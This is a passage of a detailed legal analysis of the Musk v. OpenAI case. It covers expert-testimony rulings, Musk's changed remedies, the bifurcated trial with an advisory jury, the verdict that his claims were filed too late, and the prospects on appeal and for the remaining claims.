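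The defendants asked the judge to exclude four of Wazzan's opinions. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence and *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, a judge must exclude expert testimony based on an unreliable method. The defendants argued that Wazzan had followed no accepted method and had picked convenient factors. They said he had not divided the gains between Musk's different claims or contributions, and had not shown that the alleged wrongs caused those gains. They also accused him of double counting, because he assumed that Microsoft's stake in the company should flow back to the nonprofit.

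On 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers refused to exclude the damages expert's testimony. She had told the lawyers twelve days earlier that she found the report "not particularly persuasive", but the test was whether the method was sound enough for jurors to hear. She reasoned that start-ups are unusual things to value and that the facts of the case were new. The complaint about convenient factors affected how much weight the testimony deserved, not whether to admit it. An expert on damages may assume that the defendants are liable and leave other witnesses to prove what caused the gains. She said she could deal with double counting after the trial, since Musk could not recover the same money twice.

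The judge was right about causation and double counting, but lenient about Wazzan's method. She wrote in her order that he had explained how his four factors led to 50 to 75 percent, but she did not set out the steps. Another expert could weigh the same four factors and arrive at 10 percent.

### Musk gives up the money

Wazzan said at his deposition that all of the OpenAI gains he had calculated were the nonprofit's. Musk was accusing others of looting that charity, but in his first notice of remedies, filed on 16 January, he asked the court to give him those gains, up to $109 billion.

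He changed course on 7 April. That day his lawyer Marc Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk was "not seeking a single dollar for himself". Musk's amended notice made four requests, and OpenAI responded to each of them three days later:

| Musk's request | OpenAI's main objections |
|---|---|
| Return all wrongful gains, including Microsoft's, to the nonprofit | Musk may not sue on the nonprofit's behalf, and he has not said which gains he means or who should pay |
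| Order the nonprofit and its companies to keep OpenAI's "original charter commitments", with the court supervising future products, fundraising and deals | A federal court would have to oversee a business indefinitely and take over the attorneys general's role |
| Remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and Altman and Brockman as officers | California law does not let a former donor or former director ask for this |
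| Undo the restructuring of October 2025 | Two attorneys general approved it, and Musk did not try to stop it when OpenAI announced the final version |

OpenAI accused Musk of a "legal ambush", a charge reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk of ‘Ambush’ as $100 Billion-Plus Trial Looms* (2026). Its complaint about timing was fair. In March the judge had asked Musk's lawyer whether he wanted the same remedy on all four claims against OpenAI, and the lawyer had said yes. Her ruling on Wazzan relied partly on how well his approach fitted that remedy, and Musk abandoned the remedy 13 days later. Discovery had closed, so OpenAI could not question anyone about why Altman should be removed. Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that his concern was with earlier restructurings and "not this [2025] transaction itself".

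On the substance, though, the new request for money suited the trust claim better than the old one. A person who enforces a charitable trust normally recovers the property for the charity, because it was never his. OpenAI answered that the new request made the claim derivative, meaning that Musk was suing on the nonprofit's behalf instead of his own, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. But the January order allowed him to enforce the alleged trust as its settlor, and that right would be of little use if he could not ask the court to return the charity's property.

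The request to remove Altman was weaker. Under section 5223 of the California Corporations Code, as OpenAI described it, only a director, enough of the members or the attorney general can ask a court to remove a director. Musk was none of these, and both of the cases Musk cited had been brought by California's attorney general. OpenAI had argued in its motion for summary judgment that section 5142 of the same code did not cover a Delaware corporation. If section 5223 does not cover one either, Musk would have needed some other law that gave him the right to seek Altman's removal.

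The money Musk requested would also have added less to the nonprofit than it seemed. *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial* (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026) reported that he wanted as much as $134 billion to go to OpenAI's charitable arm. But by Wazzan's account, up to $109 billion of that was the nonprofit's own gain, and an order to return it would have moved money from the nonprofit to itself. The only new money would have been Microsoft's part and anything that Altman, Brockman or OpenAI's other investors and employees had to give up. Wazzan had not calculated what Altman and Brockman had gained.

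Gonzalez Rogers was still concerned that Musk would use the trial to enrich himself. In a further filing, Musk said he would not "seek an award for himself, xAI, or any fund that he controls", according to MLex's *Musk pledges no direct financial benefit in US OpenAI case* (2026). He preferred that any award go directly to the charity and "irrevocably" committed himself to that if the law allowed it. This addressed the objection that a competitor would receive OpenAI's money, but Musk still had an interest in the outcome because xAI would probably gain if a court removed OpenAI's leaders and undid its financing.

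### Why the verdict became advisory

All four of the April requests were for equitable relief, so a jury had much less to decide as of right. On 13 April the judge closed a hearing to the public without giving a reason. Daily Journal's *Judge closes Musk-OpenAI hearing, signals possible split trial ahead* (2026) reported that she said afterwards she might split the trial, and linked the idea to Musk's new remedies.

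The judge proposed trying liability first and remedies second, with an advisory jury for the first part. Musk, OpenAI and Microsoft accepted on 16 April (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury*). She issued the order late the next day, reversing what she had written in March (Daily Journal, 2026, *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*).

The parties agreed that the jury for the liability phase would sit "on an advisory basis for all counts", and the judge was to decide remedies without a jury. MLex's *Musk, OpenAI, Microsoft agree to bifurcate looming US trial on for-profit conversion* (2026) summarised the deal as having the jury advise on remedies, but the filing it quotes does not support this.

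The words "all counts" mattered because the fraud claims were still in the case on 16 April. The Supreme Court's 1959 decision in *Beacon Theatres v. Westover* generally requires a jury to settle any facts that legal and equitable claims share before the judge rules on the equitable claims. If Musk had insisted on a binding jury for fraud, its findings about what he knew, and when, could have bound the judge on the trust claim as well. By agreeing to an advisory jury, both sides gave up the chance of a binding verdict.

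### The fraud claims go

Within a few days Musk asked to drop his claims of fraud and constructive fraud. The judge agreed on 24 April, the last Friday before the trial (Mealey's, *2 Fraud Claims Dropped From Upcoming Musk-OpenAI Trial*, 2026). That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants, and a claim of aiding and abetting against Microsoft. Press accounts that counted two surviving claims left out the one against Microsoft.

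Musk said he wanted to "streamline" the case. *Musk Drops Fraud Claims Days Before OpenAI Trial*, an article on the minor news site The Slop, says he wanted jurors to focus on whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission rather than on the details of fraud law, and credits Reuters for this point. OpenAI saw the move as more of the evasiveness it had complained about earlier in the month. According to the same site, OpenAI's lawyers told the judge five days before the trial that Musk "still refuses to state plainly what claims he will pursue".

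Musk had good reasons besides simplicity to drop the fraud claim. He would have had to prove that Altman or Brockman was lying in 2017, and that he had believed them. At most about a quarter of his donations came after the assurances he was relying on. A fraud claim also drew attention to 2017, when by his own account he suspected a swindle, which helped OpenAI argue that he had sued too late. On the trust claim, he could say that the breach itself came in 2023. He would also have had trouble claiming that someone cheated him out of his money while promising to take none.

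Musk gave up his only claim against OpenAI that could succeed without a trust or implied agreement. He also gave up his best chance of winning punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating the plaintiff. The judge had already written in March that she was unlikely to allow them.

### What jurors could hear

In Pretrial Order No. 2, the judge also ruled on many requests to keep evidence from the jury. She repeatedly explained her limits on a subject by saying she did not want a "mini-trial" about it.

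The judge let Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, testify for Musk on everything except his opinion that the risks of AI could become catastrophic. OpenAI had wanted to keep him out altogether, partly because he offered no opinion on its own safety practices.

Russell cited probabilities of human extinction, but Musk's side confirmed at the March hearing that he did not adopt them as his own. Gonzalez Rogers reasoned that an expert may not simply repeat what others have said outside court, and that unsupported probabilities of extinction could prejudice jurors far more than inform them. When the subject came up again during the trial, she said existential risk was outside its scope.

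The ruling was sensible, since the chance that AI will kill everyone has no bearing on whether Musk attached conditions to his gifts. But it put him at some disadvantage. He helped found OpenAI because he feared AI, and jurors who shared that fear might have found it easier to believe that he had insisted on conditions.

Another group of rulings concerned Altman's dismissal and return in November 2023. OpenAI's witnesses could say that it had consulted lawyers about these events, but not that a prominent law firm, WilmerHale, had carried out an independent investigation. Musk could not use a *Wall Street Journal* article about the dismissal because it was hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. He could use testimony about an article in *The Economist* because Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former board members, had written it themselves.

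Musk also wanted to show jurors posts from May 2024 in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he had left. Musk argued that the posts helped show he could not have discovered OpenAI's transformation sooner. The judge answered that, by his own earlier account, Musk had concluded in 2023 that OpenAI was becoming a for-profit venture and had hired lawyers that year, so posts from 2024 could not explain his delay.

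The judge let the defendants ask a good deal about Musk. They could question him about xAI, including its corporate structure and how far it competed with OpenAI, because his credibility and financial motives were at issue. They could raise his relationship with Shivon Zilis, which affected her credibility as a witness and her role as a go-between. They could also ask about his political activities, which were relevant to whether he had used political power against competitors, and his attendance at Burning Man in 2017, which was relevant to how closely he had followed the negotiations that OpenAI said were taking place then.

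The judge would not let OpenAI raise Musk's possible ketamine use. Musk had testified that he could not recall whether he took the drug during the negotiations, and OpenAI had no other evidence that he had used it or of how it might have affected his memory.

Musk won one important exclusion. Jurors would not hear that neither attorney general had objected to OpenAI's restructuring. This protected him less because the jury's verdict was only advisory. The judge would make the final decision, and she had already read everything she kept from the jury and could not forget it, though judges are supposed to set aside evidence they exclude.

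### The nine jurors and their instructions

Choosing the jury took about five hours on 27 April. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine* (2026) reported that the judge and the lawyers reduced a pool of 40 people to nine. Several candidates disliked Musk, some because of his work for the Trump administration. Only one said he could not put his feelings aside, and the judge dismissed him. She refused the parties' other requests to remove people for bias. "The reality is that people don't like him," she said of Musk, and added that many people don't like Altman either.

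Two days later OpenAI and Microsoft objected to Musk's statement that a victory for OpenAI could destroy charitable giving in America. According to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft ask judge to instruct jury on Musk statements* (2026), they asked the judge to tell jurors that their verdict "does not create legal precedent". The proposed instruction was accurate, since jury verdicts do not set precedent and this one would not bind even the judge in the case.

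On 14 May, after closing arguments, the judge gave the jurors 17 pages of instructions. They had to answer the questions on the verdict form unanimously.

### The eight questions

MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) noted that the questions about deadlines could "short-circuit" the rest of the jury's work. Chakraborty gives the fullest account of the form but numbers only questions 1 and 3. The rest of the order in this table is an inference, based on the fact that three claims with two questions each, plus two defences, make eight.

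| Question | What jurors had to decide | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did Musk sue too late for breach of charitable trust? | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation |
| 2 | If not, did he prove the breach? | The same three |
| 3 | Did he sue too late for unjust enrichment? | Altman, Brockman, the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC |
| 4 | If not, did he prove unjust enrichment? | The same four |
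| 5 | Did he sue too late for aiding and abetting? | Microsoft |
| 6 | If not, did he prove it? | Microsoft |
| 7 | Did laches bar his claims? | The defendants raising it |
| 8 | Did unclean hands bar his claims? | The defendants raising it |

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC is the for-profit company that came out of the October 2025 restructuring. Only these two remained of the 18 OpenAI entities in the January order. In March the judge had told the parties to agree on how a verdict would affect the various entities, which may explain the shorter list. OpenAI had objected to putting Altman and Brockman on the form because Musk had no method for calculating what either man had gained, but both names stayed.

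If jurors answered yes to Question 1, they had to skip the merits of the trust claim and go to Question 3. If they answered yes to that as well, they had to stop. They answered yes to both, so they did not decide whether a trust existed, whether anyone had breached it or what Microsoft had known.

The instruction to stop let jurors clear Microsoft without considering its deadline. Suing OpenAI too late did not prove that Musk had also sued Microsoft too late, because he could have known that OpenAI was breaking its word before he had any reason to think that Microsoft was knowingly helping. Skipping Microsoft's deadline probably made little difference, though. It fell three months after the one for the trust claim, so jurors who thought that Musk knew enough by the earlier date could have found the Microsoft claim timely only by deciding that he learned of Microsoft's part separately, and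 later.

### Laches and unclean hands

The last two questions concerned equitable defences. Laches bars a claim when the plaintiff waited unreasonably long and the delay harmed the defendant. The statute of limitations also bars late claims, but it applies whether or not the delay hurt anyone. If jurors had decided that Musk discovered the wrong only in late 2022, his suit would have met the legal deadlines, but the defendants could still have argued that he let OpenAI raise and spend billions before he objected. That argument would have been hard to win, because courts are usually slow to accept laches when the plaintiff has met the statutory deadline.

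The unclean hands doctrine bars a plaintiff from equitable relief if he has behaved unconscionably in the same matter. OpenAI based this defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its employees for a rival AI business, according to Law360. But recruiting a competitor's staff is common and usually lawful, and it has no obvious connection with whether OpenAI kept promises about his donations. The defence would be stronger for any recruiting he did while he co-chaired OpenAI's board and owed it loyalty.

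Musk's change of remedies weakened this defence further. Unclean hands is meant to stop a wrongdoer from profiting with a court's help. By the trial, Musk had promised to take nothing, so rejecting his claims because of his own misconduct would have hurt the charity he wanted the money to go to.

### What remained for the judge

Gonzalez Rogers kept the final decision on liability and all of the second phase. If Musk won, she would make the most consequential decisions without input from the jury: how much the defendants had to give up and who would receive it, whether Altman and Brockman could keep their posts, and whether to reverse a restructuring that OpenAI's investors had relied on for more than six months.

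The judge was legally free to reject the jury's verdict on liability, but Local News Matters reported before the verdict that she had said she was likely to follow it. Afterwards she was firmer, saying "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," according to Michigan Public. January's headlines about a jury deciding the case were therefore wrong about who had the legal power to decide, though they were roughly right that the jury's view would prevail.

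She turned to remedies without waiting for that view. According to Daily Journal's *Remedies phase in OpenAI charitable trust trial begins Monday* (2026), the second phase was due to start on Monday 18 May. The jurors began to deliberate the same day.

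## The verdict and the appeal

The jury began deliberating at 8:30 a.m. on Monday 18 May. While it deliberated, Gonzalez Rogers opened the remedies phase. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, had been testifying for about an hour when the judge's courtroom deputy handed her a note at 10:23. "We have a verdict," she announced, according to an NPR report carried by Michigan Public.

All nine jurors, six women and three men, agreed that Musk had filed both his claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, too late. They had heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*, and they deliberated for less than two hours.

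The jury's verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it immediately. She said that the court would "accept the jury's findings as its own" and dismissed the claims from the bench, Gold and Delouya of CNN reported. Law360 reported that she told the parties a brief written ruling would follow. The dismissal ended the remedies phase on Wazzan's first morning.

Microsoft won without jurors reaching the claim against it, as Law360 reported. They answered only two questions on the verdict form, and neither concerned Microsoft. The Daily Journal wrote, incorrectly, that the jury found for the company because Musk had missed the deadline. According to Local News Matters, the aiding-and-abetting claim failed because the trust claim did. That result does not strictly follow from a finding that Musk sued too late, but both sides had agreed to the verdict form in advance (The Ringer, 2026), so Musk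 would have trouble objecting to the form now.

The jurors did not decide whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI broke its terms, whether anyone had unjustly profited, or whether Microsoft knew of a breach. They also did not reach the defences of laches and unclean hands. Musk had no contract claim left by the time of the trial, although the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* includes breach of a founding contract among the claims that came too late.

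### How a disputed question got a quick answer

In January the judge found a genuine dispute about when Musk should have discovered the alleged wrong. Four months later nine jurors quickly agreed on an answer. The two results are compatible because the tests were different. To reach trial, Musk needed only an account that a reasonable jury could accept. The jurors then had to decide which account was more likely, and they were free to disbelieve him.

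That freedom mattered because Musk's explanation for the delay depended heavily on his own word. The Daily Journal reported that William Savitt, the lead lawyer opposing him, said all the evidence apart from Musk's testimony supported the defendants. That was an exaggeration, since Altman's message agreeing that OpenAI's valuation "feels bad" helped Musk, and so did the 2019 email about investors who should never expect a profit. But most of the documents from before August 2021 hurt his case, and he needed jurors to believe his explanations of them. The Ringer wrote that his story of three phases of growing doubt "didn't really seem to capture the jury's attention", though this is one observer's impression, as the jurors gave no reasons.

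The January order never addressed the deadline for the trust claim, although the Daily Journal wrote that Gonzalez Rogers had twice left that deadline to the jury. After Musk dropped fraud from the case, unjust enrichment was the only claim whose timing both the order and the jury considered.

The verdict form helps explain why the jury decided so quickly. Jurors could disagree about Altman's honesty, Brockman's diary and the meaning of a charitable trust, or even believe that Altman stole a charity, and still agree that Musk had waited too long. They had to agree that he should have known before the cutoff, but not on the exact day. NPR took the verdict to mean that Musk "took note" of the alleged breach more than three years before he sued, but jurors did not have to go that far. It was enough that a reasonable person with his information would have started asking questions.

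### "A calendar technicality"

Musk complained that he had lost on a "calendar technicality" and that nobody had ruled on the merits. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he said of Altman and Brockman, in a statement quoted by Law360. His lawyer Steven Molo told the Daily Journal that there was no finding on breach of trust and that the evidence for it was "quite strong". Savitt replied outside the courthouse that the decision was "a substantive one". He said the jury had found that Musk delayed his claims to use them as a weapon against a competitor.

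Both sides overstated their case. Musk is right that the merits remain undecided, but the deadline was more than a technicality. What he knew and when was a question of fact, and the lawyers spent much of the trial disputing it. Deadlines also protect people from having to defend old decisions after memories have faded and others have invested based on them. By August 2024, Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion. Savitt attributed to the jury a finding about Musk's motives, but the verdict form had no question about them.

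Gonzalez Rogers said from the bench that there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding", and that this was why she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

Musk then called her a "terrible activist Oakland judge" who had used the jury as a "fig leaf" (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He is right that the decision was legally hers, but she had sent his case to trial over OpenAI's objections, and his own lawyers had agreed to an advisory jury a month earlier.

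He also said he would appeal because the outcome created "a precedent to loot charities". Jury verdicts and trial judges' rulings do not bind other courts, but a published decision by the appeals court would bind federal judges across the western states. Musk's appeal is therefore more likely than the verdict to set a precedent.

Outside observers mostly found the ending unsatisfying. James Rubinowitz, a lawyer who teaches a course on AI in litigation at Cardozo School of Law, told Local News Matters that the jury "never reached a single question this trial was supposed to answer". He added that OpenAI had won, but that the worst documents about its governance were now permanently in the public record. Those documents could still matter, since Musk's delay does not stop an attorney general from acting on them.

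Others had expected Musk to lose, though not necessarily because of timing. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, quotes her Fortune colleague Jeremy Kahn, who wrote during the trial that most legal analysts thought the case weak. Kahn had long assumed that "the lawsuit itself was the whole point" and was surprised that Musk did not settle. Goldman thought the verdict could clear the way for OpenAI to go public.

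### What an appeals court would review

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reports only that he had announced an appeal, although its headline suggests he had already filed one.

Musk might have to wait to appeal, because a party usually cannot do so until the trial court has dealt with every claim in the lawsuit, and phase two was still pending. Molo told Local News Matters that he expected to ask for permission to appeal without waiting. The usual route is Rule 54(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge enter final judgment on some claims if she finds "no just reason for delay". Gonzalez Rogers would have good grounds to agree, since she had separated the two groups of claims herself and they raise mostly different legal questions. Once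 she entered such a judgment, Musk would normally have 30 days to file a notice of appeal.

Because the jury was advisory, the Ninth Circuit reviews the judge's own findings, which explains Shari Diamond's remark to Bloomberg Law about "no standing". It would review a binding verdict for whether substantial evidence supported it. Rule 52 requires the judge to state her findings of fact and conclusions of law separately, aloud in court or in writing.

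An appeals court can set aside a finding of fact only if it is "clearly erroneous". In *Anderson v. Bessemer City* (1985), the Supreme Court explained that when the evidence permits two views, a trial judge's choice between them cannot be clear error. Appeals courts defer even more to findings that depend on whether a witness was believable, because the trial judge, unlike the appeals judges, watched the witness testify.

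The January ruling sent Musk's unjust enrichment claim to trial partly because the evidence about timing could support either side. Under this standard, if the evidence could still support either side after the trial, the judge was entitled to choose OpenAI's version, and the Ninth Circuit should leave her choice alone. According to a Reuters report cited by Goldman, the judge herself suggested that Musk might face an uphill battle because timing was a factual question.

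The judge's explanation from the bench gives Musk a possible argument on appeal. "Substantial evidence" is the test for reviewing someone else's verdict, and a judge can think a jury's finding meets that test while disagreeing with it. She largely addressed this problem by accepting the findings as the court's own. But the jury gave only two answers, which don't identify what should have alerted Musk or when. If her written ruling also leaves this out, the Ninth Circuit could send the case back for fuller findings, which would probably delay the result rather than change it.

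Musk has a better chance on questions of law, which appeals judges decide afresh. His most promising argument is that the 2023 deal with Microsoft was a separate breach with its own three-year deadline for suing. The jurors reportedly heard a stricter rule, under which early knowledge barred the whole claim. If the judge adopted their answer under that rule, she may never have considered whether the 2023 deal was a separate breach. Musk would still have to show that his lawyers raised the point at trial, and that the deal was a new wrong rather than a larger version of the old arrangement.

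Most of Musk's complaints about excluded evidence would not help his appeal. Law360 reported that Gonzalez Rogers kept AI safety largely out of the trial and would not let the lawyers respond to jurors' questions about it. Even if she was too strict, the risks of AI have nothing to do with when Musk should have discovered a breach. She also excluded a former OpenAI executive's posts from May 2024, which are more relevant to that question, but they were written after Musk had hired lawyers and could hardly have changed the finding.

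Even if Musk won his appeal, a court would still have to decide whether a trust existed before he could win the case. OpenAI could also defend its victory on grounds that the jury never considered, including its argument that a donor has no right to bring the trust claim. The Ninth Circuit might then have to rule on the part of the January order that OpenAI had been unable to appeal.

Reports from May 2026 show that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal, but whether they filed a notice of appeal is unconfirmed. A notice that reached the Ninth Circuit that summer belongs to another lawsuit, in which Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. Judge Rita Lin of San Francisco dismissed that suit in June because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li, to take the secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s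 xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported the appeal in July.

### The claims still waiting in phase two

The verdict did not decide the nine counts, most of them about competition, that Gonzalez Rogers had put on hold in 2025. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, reported on the day of the verdict that Musk's team was preparing for a "potential" second phase, but left open whether Musk would pursue it.

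The trial made that phase look less promising for him. A plaintiff who alleges monopolisation must show that the defendant has the power to dominate a market, and witnesses had spent three weeks describing how fiercely AI companies compete. The judge, who would also hear the antitrust claims, remarked afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Her comment was not a finding, and those claims will need their own evidence about particular markets and agreements.

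These claims are less likely to fail for being filed too late. Federal antitrust law allows four years to sue for damages, and Musk founded xAI only in 2023, so any injury to xAI as a competitor was recent when it joined the lawsuit in November 2024.

Musk's companies have a separate antitrust case against OpenAI in Texas over Apple's decision to build ChatGPT into its devices. Apple has settled with Musk's business, now called SpaceXAI, and the Texas court refused to let OpenAI see the terms, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. A ruling in the Texas case would not resolve the counts in Oakland.

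OpenAI's counterclaims are also still pending. In August 2025, Gonzalez Rogers denied Musk's request to dismiss them, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (2025). To win, OpenAI would have to prove that Musk's $97.4 billion offer for its assets was a sham and that his conduct damaged its business. Savitt's description of the lawsuit as an attempt "to sabotage a competitor" closely matches that theory, but the jury's two answers don't help prove it. OpenAI may also have less reason to pursue the counterclaims now that it has defeated the claims that threatened its structure, especially if a second trial would put Altman back on the witness stand while the company is trying to sell its shares.
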